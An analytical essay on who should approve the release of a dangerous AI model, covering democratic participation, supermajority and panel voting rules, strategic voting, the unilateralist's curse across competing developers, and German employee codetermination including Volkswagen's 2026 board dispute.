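For the hacking model, a representative assembly has an advantage over a vote of users because it can include people who have never used AI. A later section examines the evidence on whether such assemblies decide well. Even if a good assembly refused to release the model, others might still leak or reproduce it. Meta restricted the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. When Google researchers withheld the code for a method of imitating images, an outsider reproduced it in 11 days.

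In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the call for wider participation. Himmelreich objects that much of AI does not involve the kind of power that needs democratic approval, and that participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also take people's time and money, which could itself be unjust, and popular decisions might overlook moral problems. Himmelreich also thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters, and would rather make existing public administration more democratic than add new votes.

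Supporters of public participation start from a different view of how much power AI has. *The Right to AI* (2025) points to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place, and argues that without public participation an unaccountable elite will govern them. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues identify eight sceptical arguments they consider plausible but mistaken. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes collective decisions about a system's objectives, design and infrastructure, as well as the data people supply.

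Himmelreich's point about duplication is convincing where a public body already does the job. A user vote on whether a medical device is safe would add little to a competent regulator's assessment. But no legislature has yet set the limit on catastrophic risk that the hacking example calls for, so an assembly would not duplicate anything there. The objection about cost, like the earlier objection to reserving decisions about models, is weaker for rare releases than for routine updates.

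A company may lack the authority to fill this gap itself. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2022 that technology companies can make the global governance of AI more transparent and accountable but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic. An assembly is less independent if the company chooses its questions and can dismiss it. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the constitution that sets out Anthropic's principles for Claude. Anthropic openly explains what it wants Claude to value, but that does not mean the public has agreed to it.

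Some recent proposals try to supply that permission through public bodies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that developers' rules could come from industry codes supervised by a regulator or from professional and municipal bodies. An institution that received the public's proposals would have to adopt them or justify not doing so. This duty is stronger than ordinary consultation because the institution must give its reasons publicly, but it does not give the public a right of approval. A company could begin with such a duty and hand over more power later. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out milestones for moving decisions towards democratic control.

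Consent can also change after a release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that citizens' power over a government includes the ability to withdraw consent, and that the public should likewise be able to collectively report problems with a model in use. A developer could respond to such reports by restricting a model that runs on its own computers. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that after an open-weight release, there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

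### Which groups would get an approval right?

The views above give different answers for the hacking model. Most of them do not address model releases, so the table extends their reasoning to this case. A "voice" here means a right to be consulted.

| View | Shareholders | Employees | Users | Others at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected principle, in full | Approval right, shared with everyone | Approval right, shared with everyone | Approval right, shared with everyone | Approval right, shared with everyone |
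| All-affected principle, weaker form | Voice | Voice | Voice | Voice |
| All-subjected principle | Nothing | Approval right over rules for their own work; voice on the release | Voice, if they cannot easily leave | Nothing, or a voice if their interests require it |
| Companies as states | Nothing for Dahl; approval right in a two-chamber company | Approval right | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ownership by people with similar interests | Approval right, usually | Nothing, usually | Nothing | Nothing |
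| Existing public institutions | No new right | No new right | Voice as citizens | Voice as citizens, where the institution represents them |
| Representative assembly | Voice as witnesses | Voice as witnesses | Approval right, through the sample | Approval right, through the sample |

Only the full all-affected principle and the representative assembly give the Kenyan patients any say in approval, and the assembly does so only if it includes members from Kenya. The assembly is much more practical, but its majority could still outvote people in the patients' position. To protect them, it would need a limit on the risk a majority may impose or a supermajority rule.

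Employees' consent cannot replace the patients' consent, because employees may gain from the same release that endangers the patients. Hearing from employees is still useful, because they may know about a fault that managers have ignored.

### People who cannot vote

A release will affect children and people who do not exist yet. Goodin accepts that the all-affected principle covers their interests, although nobody can collect their votes. Parents are reasonable guardians of their children's interests, and some theorists would give parents extra votes to cast on their children's behalf.

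Guardianship works less well for the distant future. If a new generation arrives every 30 years and everyone has two children, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years from now. (Goodin's text gives 256, the figure for the eighth generation.) Few people can imagine what those descendants will want, or care about each of them as they do about their own children. Each descendant also has hundreds of other ancestors, so any one ancestor could leave the job to somebody else.

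Goodin therefore prefers to limit what present majorities may do. A legislature could appoint a Commissioner for the Future and list the duties the commissioner should enforce. A later majority could ignore or abolish the office, but Goodin argues that this would be undemocratic because it would override people who are entitled to protection and cannot vote for it.

Goodin also holds that each generation should be free to make its own laws. This supports a stricter test for publishing a model's weights than for offering the same model as a service, because no later government can undo the publication. The argument is not decisive, since withholding a useful model can also lead to deaths. Someone appointed to protect future people would have to weigh both kinds of loss. Because those people cannot dismiss a guardian who serves them badly, the guardian would need a written standard for weighing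 the losses, such as a maximum yearly risk of catastrophe.

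## How large a majority should a decision need?

A seat in an assembly does not protect someone whom the other members can outvote. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to release the hacking model, and ten of them, like the Kenyan patients, could be hurt by it and would gain almost nothing. Under simple majority rule, 51 of the other 90 can approve the release. A two-thirds rule requires 67 votes, so the ten could block the release if they found 24 allies. They could block it alone only if the rule required at least 91 votes, but then any ten members could block a release that the other 90 wanted for good reasons.

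In *What is special about the proportion?*, List (2003) gives two reasons for requiring a larger majority. When a question has no correct answer because people want different things, a supermajority protects minorities. When there is a fact to discover, as in a criminal trial, a supermajority can make the worse kind of mistake rarer. A model release raises both kinds of question, because it involves a technical judgement and a choice about how much risk to accept.

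### Why start from a simple majority?

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, describe them roughly as follows:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes, although the result may be a tie.
- It treats voters equally, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
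- It treats the two options equally. If a certain number of votes is enough to approve a proposal, the same number is enough to reject it.
- It responds to votes in the right direction. An option never loses because somebody switched to it, and when there is a tie, one switch breaks it.

A supermajority rule breaks the third condition. If a board of seven needs five votes to release a model, four members who want the release lose to three who don't. The rule still treats the members equally, because any three of them can block a release. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* makes this point about equal treatment in defence of such rules. May's theorem therefore shows that a supermajority rule gives up equal treatment of the two options, but it does not prove that every decision should treat them equally. Criminal courts, for example, deliberately make it harder to convict than to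 acquit.

The political scientist Douglas Rae considered someone joining a committee without knowing what it will vote on. The committee may do something this person opposes or block something they favour. If both outcomes are equally bad, and the person is as likely to be on one side as the other, simple majority rule gives them the best chance of getting what they want. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that no other rule does as well.

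Suppose each member of a five-person committee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to favour a proposal, and three votes are needed to pass it. A member who favours it gets their way if at least two of the other four also favour it, which happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of those four votes. A member who opposes it gets their way if at most two of the others favour it, which also happens in 11 of the 16.

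| Votes required | Member gets the outcome they want | Committee does something they oppose | Committee blocks something they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 68.75% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 34.4% |
| 5 of 5 | 53.1% | 0% | 46.9% |

Requiring unanimity is hardly better for the member than deciding by coin toss. It blocks every proposal the member opposes, but also 15 of every 16 that the member supports.

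Rae's result depends on people not knowing which side they will be on, and the patients do know. Suppose one of the committee's five members always opposes releases like this one, while each of the other four favours them 80% of the time. The committee then overrules that member 82% of the time if a release needs three votes, 41% if it needs four, and never if it needs five.

### When an unwanted action does more harm

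Rae also assumed that an unwanted action and a blocked one are equally bad. An unwanted action might instead hurt a member *m* times as much as a blocked one. If the harm of one blocked action is 1, multiplying the harms by the chances in the table gives an expected harm of (5*m* + 5)/32 when three votes are needed, (*m* + 11)/32 when four are needed, and 15/32 under unanimity. Four votes are therefore better than three when *m* is above 1.5, and unanimity is better than four when *m* is above 4.

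These are low numbers. A patient who gains nothing from the hacking model and might die because of it could easily put *m* above 4, even after allowing for how unlikely that death is. But if a blocked action is the worse outcome and *m* is below two thirds, the same formula means the committee should act whenever two of its five members want to. Someone waiting for a drug that a model could help discover might prefer that rule. A supermajority requirement for releases is fair to a group only if its members would, on the whole, lose more from an unwanted release than from an unwanted refusal.

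So far this section has left out the time and effort it takes to reach a decision. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock included them in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* starts from "external costs", the harm a person expects from decisions that other people make against their wishes. This expected harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody would agree to a decision they expected to harm them.

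In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with oil drilling. An owner with more modern equipment than most might want a collective limit on drilling, because each owner's drilling affects the others. But if a simple majority sets the quotas, the owners of older equipment could vote themselves larger shares. The owner with modern equipment may still prefer that to no limit, but only a right to refuse would remove the danger completely.

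Buchanan and Tullock weigh this expected harm against the effort of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who must agree. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they point out that dictatorship would be the best system if only this effort mattered, because nobody would have to persuade anyone. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort. In the committee of five, suppose *m* is 5. Requiring four votes instead of three cuts a member's expected harm from 0.94 to 0.50, but requiring all five cuts it only to 0.47. If the effort of persuading the last member is a burden of more than 0.03 on each of the others, or about 3% of the harm of a blocked action, they should require only four votes.

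Requiring every director's vote for a release also lets a director who has no doubts about its safety hold out until the others agree to something else in return. This problem mostly disappears when any four of the five votes are enough, because the others can go ahead without the holdout.

### Does a supermajority protect the wrong people?

A supermajority rule favours whatever happens when the vote fails. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* (2014) that such rules, meant to solve the problems of majority voting, create a new one because they produce biased judgements and then make them hard to change. In a 2023 interview with CMC Forum, Schwartzberg said that supermajority requirements had rightly blocked some constitutional amendments but had also blocked good ones, including the Equal Rights Amendment. Some of the effect is invisible, because proposals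 that cannot win enough votes never reach a vote.

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, denies that supermajorities protect minorities better than simple majorities do. On this argument, the worst-off minority most needs a good chance of overturning a decision that hurts it, and simple majority rule makes that chance as large as possible. Suppose a committee of five has adopted a lax safety threshold that benefits two of its members and endangers the other three. The three can change the threshold if that takes three votes, but if it takes four, the two who benefit can keep it indefinitely.

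This objection is serious for supermajority rules on thresholds and other policies that a later vote can reverse. It is much weaker for publishing a model's parameters, which is irreversible. It also does not apply where the rule makes a safeguard hard to loosen but easy to restore.

Goodin and List reply that the bias is sometimes justified, as the presumption of innocence is in criminal trials, but that both its direction and its size need justification. When there is no good reason to favour either option, they would avoid a one-sided supermajority. One alternative is a symmetrical rule that requires, say, two thirds of the votes to approve or to reject, and otherwise leaves the matter undecided. They prove that no rule can simultaneously give minorities a power to block, treat both options equally, and always produce a decision when one side has more votes.

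A symmetrical rule would be hard to apply to a release. If neither side reaches two thirds, the model stays unreleased, which is what the opponents wanted. To be neutral, the rule would have to send undecided cases elsewhere, for example to a second body that decides by simple majority after a fixed number of weeks.

Schwartzberg prefers slowing majorities down to raising the number of votes required. In one version, which the law professor Eric Posner describes in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, a constitutional amendment must win a majority in the legislature twice, at different times, and then be ratified. Posner objects that this also favours the status quo. Schwartzberg accepts that favouring it is sometimes right, because people need to plan their lives. Posner's objection seems correct, but a delay gives opponents time to find new evidence or change minds, while a supermajority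 requirement lets them win without doing either.

### Seven reviewers and one model

When reviewers vote on whether a model is safe, the majority required should depend on how often they are wrong and how serious their mistakes are. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied a committee of *n* people who all want the same thing but judge imperfectly. The committee accepts a project if at least *k* members approve it. Raising *k* makes the committee accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

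Suppose seven reviewers are each right 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe, and make their mistakes independently. Suppose also that one model in ten is unsafe, and that a false approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal. The last column shows the average harm from mistakes per model, counting the harm from one false refusal as 1.

| Approvals required | Unsafe models approved | Safe models refused | Average cost |
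|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.36 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.47% | 14.8% | 0.60 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 42.3% | 0.42 |
| 7 of 7 | about 0.001% | 79.0% | 0.71 |

The best rule is to require approval from six of the seven reviewers. Before anyone reviews the model, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is safe. A reviewer approves a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, so each approval multiplies the odds by four and each refusal divides them by four. With *k* approvals and 7 − *k* refusals, the odds become 9 × 4^(2*k* − 7) to 1. A release is worth the risk only if the odds are better than 1,000 to 1. Five approvals raise them to 576 to 1, which is too low, and six raise them to 9,216 to 1.

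The same calculation shows when a simple majority would do. With these reviewers and one unsafe model in ten, four votes are enough as long as a false approval is no more than 36 times as bad as a false refusal. Five votes are best if it is 36 to 576 times as bad, six if it is 576 to 9,216 times as bad, and seven above that. Choosing *k* therefore means deciding how much worse a disaster is than a delay. Reviewers should not make that choice, just as they should not set their own standard of proof.

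A six-vote rule would still refuse more than four in ten safe models. A developer might test a refused model further and ask for another vote. That is reasonable if the new tests are informative, but it weakens the rule if managers resubmit the same model without new evidence. Under a five-vote rule, three independent attempts would raise an unsafe model's chance of approval from 0.47% to 1.4%.

Two separate majorities can be better than one large one. Suppose two panels of seven each review the model from scratch, and each must approve it by at least four votes. Together they approve 0.11% of unsafe models and refuse 6.6% of safe ones, so they make fewer mistakes of both kinds than one panel that needs five votes. This takes twice as many reviews, and it works only if the second panel's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the same people vote twice on the same evidence, the second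 vote adds nothing. So Schwartzberg's slower majorities are a good substitute for a supermajority when the delay produces new information.

### Two thirds of how many?

In this model, a vote's reliability depends on its margin, which is the number of approvals minus the number of refusals. The fraction that approves, which legal documents usually use to define a supermajority, is a poor guide. List gives the example of a jury that divides 10 to 2 and a body of 1,000 that divides 504 to 496. Both margins are eight, so the two votes are equally strong evidence if every member is equally good at judging and makes mistakes independently.

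For the costs in the example, approvals must outnumber refusals by at least four, or by five if the panel has an odd number of members. The required share therefore falls as the panel grows, from 6 of 7 reviewers (86%) to 13 of 21 (62%) and 53 of 101 (52%). Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should grow more slowly than the membership. They also found that if reviewers are equally likely to make either kind of mistake, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows.

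List shows that a fixed fraction would be right only if each reviewer became less reliable in a particular way as the panel grew. In that case, a very large panel would no longer be almost certain to reach the right answer. Reviewers might become less reliable if people in large groups read the evidence less carefully, but List could not say whether reliability falls in the required way. This argument doesn't apply to fractions used to protect minorities, because a group with 10% of the seats needs a rule stated in shares of the total.

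Reviewers also differ in skill. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that each vote should then count in proportion to the logarithm of the reviewer's odds of being right. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and one who is right 94% of the time has odds of about 16 to 1. Since 16 is 4 squared, the better reviewer's vote should count twice as much. The vote of someone who is right half the time should count for nothing. It would be hard to measure reviewers' skill precisely enough to use these weights when dangerous releases are rare, but the result is a reason not to add members who know little just to make a panel larger.

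The amount of reviewing also matters. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee, in which everyone evaluates every project, with a hierarchy, in which a project moves to the next person only if the last one approved it. A hierarchy of seven people accepts the same projects as a committee of seven that requires unanimity. But the hierarchy stops at the first refusal, so in the example it would need an average of 3.7 reviews per model instead of seven.

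OpenAI's arrangement resembles a rule that two reviewers must both agree, if the Safety and Security Committee looks at every release that the chief executive approves. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Together they would approve 4% of unsafe models and refuse 36% of safe ones. A simple majority of seven such reviewers would approve about 3% of unsafe models and refuse about 3% of safe ones. Requiring two people or bodies to agree can therefore stop many releases without distinguishing well between safe and unsafe models.

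### Mistakes that everyone makes together

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Reviewers at a developer normally read the same test results, which the same staff produced with the same tools. Suppose that for one unsafe model in ten, a flaw in the evaluation makes the model look safe to every reviewer. The panel then approves at least 10% of unsafe models, whatever number of votes it requires:

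| Approvals required | Unsafe models approved, independent mistakes only | Unsafe models approved, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 13.0% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.47% | 10.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 10.03% |
| 7 of 7 | about 0.001% | 10.001% |

At six votes, the average loss per model rises from 0.42 to about 10.4. Better evidence would reduce this loss much more than a larger majority would, since going from five votes to six lowers it by only 0.14, while halving the chance of a shared flaw lowers it by about 5. OpenAI's situation before the July 2026 incident was probably closer to this case than to one with independent reviewers, because the company had underestimated its research model.

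A shared flaw also makes unanimous approval suspicious. In the example, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5% if all seven reviewers approve, but about 0.01% if one refuses, because a flaw that misled everyone would have misled that reviewer too. A panel that decides strictly by the harm each kind of mistake would do should therefore release the model after a 6 to 1 vote but hold it back after a 7 to 0 vote.

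*When Consensus Acquits* examines the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish high court that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The reason, according to the paper, is that somebody may have captured the judges, for example by bribing or intimidating them, and an honest court is hardest to tell from a captured one when all the judges agree. A vote against conviction shows that at least one judge was free to disagree.

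A developer could not copy the rule directly, because managers could get around it by asking one reviewer to cast a token refusal. But it could treat unanimous approval of a very capable model as a reason to run another test, using different methods and people who have not seen the first results. The 5% figure depends on the flaw misleading everyone completely. If a careful reviewer had some chance of noticing it, unanimous approval would be more reassuring.

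### Why unanimity can produce false approvals

Reviewers who think about how the others will vote may stop voting for what they believe. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that this can make a jury that must be unanimous more likely to convict an innocent person than a jury that needs only a smaller majority.

The same reasoning applies to a release that needs approval from all seven reviewers. A reviewer who has doubts knows that refusing will change the result only if the other six approve. But if six competent people approve, the model is probably safe and the reviewer's doubts are probably mistaken. So a reviewer who cares only about reaching the right answer has a reason to approve. The other six can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals weaker evidence than they seem. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for, nobody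 could do better by voting differently. Doubtful reviewers then approve some of the time, just often enough that each has no reason to prefer either vote.

Suppose a false approval is 50 times as bad as a false refusal. The best rule for the panel of seven is then five votes. If the company requires all seven votes instead, a reviewer with doubts approves about 41% of the time in equilibrium, and both errors become more common. The panel approves 1.1% of unsafe models instead of 0.47%, and refuses 59% of safe ones instead of 14.8%.

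Under the five-vote rule, reviewers have no reason to hide their doubts. A doubtful reviewer's vote matters only when four of the others approve and two refuse. With the reviewer's own doubts included, the evidence is 4 to 3 in favor of safety, which puts the odds of safety at 36 to 1. A release needs odds of 50 to 1, so the reviewer should refuse. Strategic voting becomes a problem when the rule requires more approvals than the evidence justifies.

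The effect is smaller when a false approval is far worse than a false refusal. If it is 1,000 times as bad, doubtful reviewers approve only 12% of the time under unanimity. The panel then approves 0.02% of unsafe models, still fewer than under the six-vote rule, but it refuses 74% of safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that as a jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero under any fixed fraction short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

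Their model assumes that jurors all want the same result and agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Each juror has some private evidence, they all vote at once without talking, and one vote against conviction means acquittal. Real juries discuss the evidence, and a jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, after which the prosecution can try again. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds these two features to the model and identifies conditions in which jurors vote honestly and unanimity works well. A release panel would normally be closer to Coughlan's jury, because its members can discuss their doubts before voting and a refusal usually leads to more tests rather than a final rejection.

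Experiments support part of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory. In 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had groups of three and six people vote in a laboratory version of a jury trial. Many people voted to convict against their own evidence when conviction required unanimity. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's prediction. When participants could hold a practice vote first, most revealed their evidence honestly.

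Having reviewers vote one after another might not solve the problem. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that, in theory, voting in turn can produce the same equilibrium as voting at once. A juror who hears several votes that conflict with their own evidence may even be more aware that their vote could decide the case. Letting reviewers explain their doubts before anyone votes seems more promising.

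The right majority also depends on the size of the panel. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, conclude that either a small unanimous jury or a large jury that doesn't require unanimity can be accurate and still reach a verdict. For a developer, this suggests that requiring unanimity from three reviewers is much easier to defend than requiring it from a board of 15.

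### When several companies can each release the model

A panel that refuses a model does not prevent its release if another company can release a similar one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when each of several people can act alone. They all mean well, but they make different mistakes about whether the action would do good. Whoever is most optimistic acts, so the action happens too often. If the action is harmful and each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

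The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions. The winner has often paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

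If a harmful action has a true value of −1, and people's estimates of it are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 1, a single person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action good. If four people judge independently and each acts when they think the action good, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%.

When several companies could each cause the same harm, the one with the weakest procedure largely determines the risk for everyone. Suppose five companies have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, and publishing any one of the models would do the damage. If one executive decides at each company, and each executive is right 80% of the time, the chance of a release is 67%. The chance falls to 59% if one company adopts the six-of-seven rule, and to 20% if four of the five do. It drops to about 0.2% only if all five adopt the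 rule.

A strict internal rule is still useful when a company's model can do something its rivals' models cannot, or when rivals are some way behind, because the rule then at least delays the harm. It is also more useful when copying is difficult. But when several companies have a capability, agreement inside one of them is a poor substitute for agreement among them. National laws have the same weakness on a larger scale. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every country makes its own rules, the country that views an action most favorably is the most likely to allow it.

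They suggest several ways to reduce the problem, some of which do not require the parties to talk. Each party could set a higher threshold for acting, because its decision to act makes a difference only when everyone else has decided against acting. In their example, if only one person could act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, at least 1. A company could raise its own threshold in this way by requiring an internal supermajority.

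A joint vote works better if the parties can arrange one. Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote among everyone capable of the action, with all of them respecting the result. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference at Asilomar the following year could settle on safety guidelines. But it is hard to decide who should vote. Companies that thought a capability too dangerous may never have developed it, so a vote among those that have it would leave out the most cautious companies, as well as the people a release would affect. A company that intends to ignore the result has little claim to a vote, though.

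When a decision requires unanimity, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which anyone can act alone and the most optimistic person decides. Their examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. If any one of seven people can block a model's release, the group will refuse a safe model 79% of the time, the same rate at which it would release an unsafe one if any member could release it alone.

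*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone mostly does good. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful. If so, the value of such a bias depends on how strongly a group already discourages action, and an AI developer under pressure to release before its rivals is unlikely to have much bias against going ahead.

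## What happens when employees share in a decision?

Employees who share in their company's decisions tend to use that power to protect their own jobs. This is the usual complaint about Germany, where the law gives employees up to half the seats on a large company's supervisory board, and a 2026 dispute at Volkswagen largely supports it. At OpenAI in 2023, employees without a formal vote made the board reinstate the chief executive it had just dismissed. Neither dispute was about releasing a dangerous model, so both are indirect evidence of how employees would vote on such a release.

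### Germany's consent lists

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with more than 500 employees, the One-Third Participation Act (*Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz*, 2004) reserves a third of the supervisory board for employee representatives. In those with more than 2,000, the Codetermination Act of 1976 gives them half. Boards with equal representation have 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce, according to Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025).

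Employees who hold half the seats have slightly less than half the power. If a vote is tied twice, the chair casts a second vote, and the shareholders' side can normally choose the chair. Ten shareholder members who vote together can therefore outvote ten employee members.

The supervisory board may not manage the company itself, but the German Stock Corporation Act (*AktG*) requires the board or the company's by-laws to name types of transaction that managers may carry out only with the board's consent. Every German stock corporation must therefore have such a list, though the Act lets each company decide what goes on it. A German AI developer could presumably include publishing a model's parameters. The supervisory board could add this without asking the shareholders, but the full board would have to do it, because the Act does not let a committee write the list.

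Managers who are refused consent can appeal to the shareholders' meeting, which can grant it by three quarters of the votes cast. The by-laws may not set a higher threshold. Employees have no vote at that meeting, so a refusal that depended on their votes stands only if more than a quarter of the votes cast there support it.

The Act also lets any member of the supervisory board demand that it meet within two weeks, and call the meeting personally if the chair does not. The board can inspect the company's records and hire experts. An employee with this right on OpenAI's board could have raised the suspicious activity that staff noticed on June 27, 2026. But OpenAI resumed its hacking tests ten days later, so even a meeting within the two-week limit might have come too late.

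### Volkswagen's two-thirds rule

Volkswagen's employees have a stronger position than the general law gives them. The Volkswagen Act, a special statute from 1960, requires two thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a production plant. That takes 14 votes on a board of 20, so any seven members can block the decision, and employees hold ten seats. The chair's second vote cannot help the shareholders' side, because it only breaks ties.

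In *Volkswagen Law*, Steitz and Waldersee trace the influence of Volkswagen's employees to the company's origins. The Nazis built the main factory partly with money from assets seized from trade unions, and after the war the British occupiers placed the company under public trusteeship. The state of Lower Saxony still has 20% of the shareholder votes.

The Act does not mention closing a plant. Closing one factory and transferring its work to another might count as a move, but it is less clear that the rule covers a simple closure. In practice the employees have relied on the support of Lower Saxony's two representatives. Together they have 12 of the 20 votes, so they can defeat any proposal without needing the two-thirds rule.

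They used this majority in July 2026. Volkswagen was losing sales to Chinese rivals. Its chief executive, Oliver Blume, wanted to cut up to 100,000 jobs in total, and four German plants were at risk of closure. The supervisory board rejected the plan by 12 votes to seven, with one seat vacant, as More and Amann reported in *Volkswagen rescue plan blocked by powerful labour faction, sources say*.

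The managers then considered taking the plan to the shareholders. Reuters' *Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?* gives the voting stakes:

| Shareholder | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Porsche SE, which represents the Porsche and Piëch families | 53.3% |
| Lower Saxony | 20% |
| Qatar | 17% |
| Others | 9.7% |

If every shareholder voted and Lower Saxony opposed the plan, Porsche SE and Qatar would have 70.3% of the votes. To reach 75%, they would need another 4.7 points, or just under half of the remaining shareholders' votes. If none of those shareholders voted, Porsche SE and Qatar would have 77.9% of the votes cast. But if Qatar sided with Lower Saxony, the plan would fail, with at most 63%.

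The managers could not be sure that three quarters of the votes was enough to overturn a refusal. The Volkswagen Act requires more than four fifths for certain major resolutions, which lets Lower Saxony alone block them. Read literally, that rule does not cover an appeal against a refusal, because it applies where the general law demands three quarters of the share capital represented at the meeting, and an appeal needs three quarters of the votes cast. The employees' side could argue that an appeal can replace only the consent required by a company's own list, and that a separate statute requires consent to move a plant. Reuters expected a long legal dispute.

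The threat was enough to settle the dispute at Volkswagen without going to court. Murphy (2026) reports in *Wie VW in letzter Minute einen Kompromiss fand* that on September 1 the management board agreed to call a shareholders' meeting if it was refused again, although Blume would have preferred a compromise. The head of the works council, which represents employees inside the company, had insisted that no plant should close. On September 3 the supervisory board unanimously approved a revised plan. In *Fear and compromise*, Amann and Steitz quote a person close to the talks who said that without a solution "the damage would have been unimaginable".

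Volkswagen won approval to cut 50,000 jobs on top of the 50,000 cuts already under way, but it postponed plans to turn its car and components divisions into separate companies, which would have weakened Lower Saxony. Amann, Steitz and Dey reported in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan* that the deal will also limit the supervisory board's influence on key decisions. The employees' side thus gave up some of its future power.

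The fate of the four plants is still disputed. *Volkswagen board approves cutting 50,000 more jobs* (McHugh, 2026) reported that the board had agreed to end car production there. The union IG Metall insists in *Der Kampf um unsere Zukunft geht weiter* (2026) that the board did not formally decide to close or phase out any of them, but accepts that their future is not secure. Volkswagen says it cannot guarantee the plants any production from 2031 to 2034 onwards and is looking for other uses for them, according to Reuters' *Main points of Volkswagen's restructuring plan*.

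By having the power to refuse, the employees won a slower and less certain end to production, even though shareholders might have overridden them. Both sides treated consent as something to trade. That is a reasonable way to divide losses between workers and investors, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a model is safe, because employees could accept a risk to strangers in return for better terms for themselves.

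### What board seats change on average

Volkswagen is too unusual to show what employee representation generally does. Simply comparing companies with and without it is also misleading, because the law ties representation to company size, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways.

A change in German law in August 1994 allowed a fairer comparison. Before then, stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform removed this duty for newly founded companies but generally kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after it. They also looked at limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to check whether founding dates alone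 explained the results.

"Labor in the Boardroom" found no effect on wages or workers' share of income, and no clear effect on profits. Companies with employee representatives on their boards had roughly 40% to 50% more fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. This is evidence against the objection that investors will hold back their money if employees share control.

Other studies mostly find small effects too. Jäger, Schoefer and Noy reviewed them in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that the effects on workers and companies were zero or slightly positive, though moderate gains in productivity, wages and job security remained possible. A 1991 Finnish law gave employees a right to representation in companies with at least 150 staff, and productivity rose slightly. Norwegian companies with employee directors pay more, but researchers traced the difference to the companies'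 size and unions.

The effects may be small partly because employees with a third of the board seats cannot block a decision. Equal representation seems to matter more. Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider found in 2018 that in German companies where employees held half the board seats, skilled employees were protected from layoffs when their industry declined, in return for wages about 3.3% lower. Unskilled manual workers were not protected.

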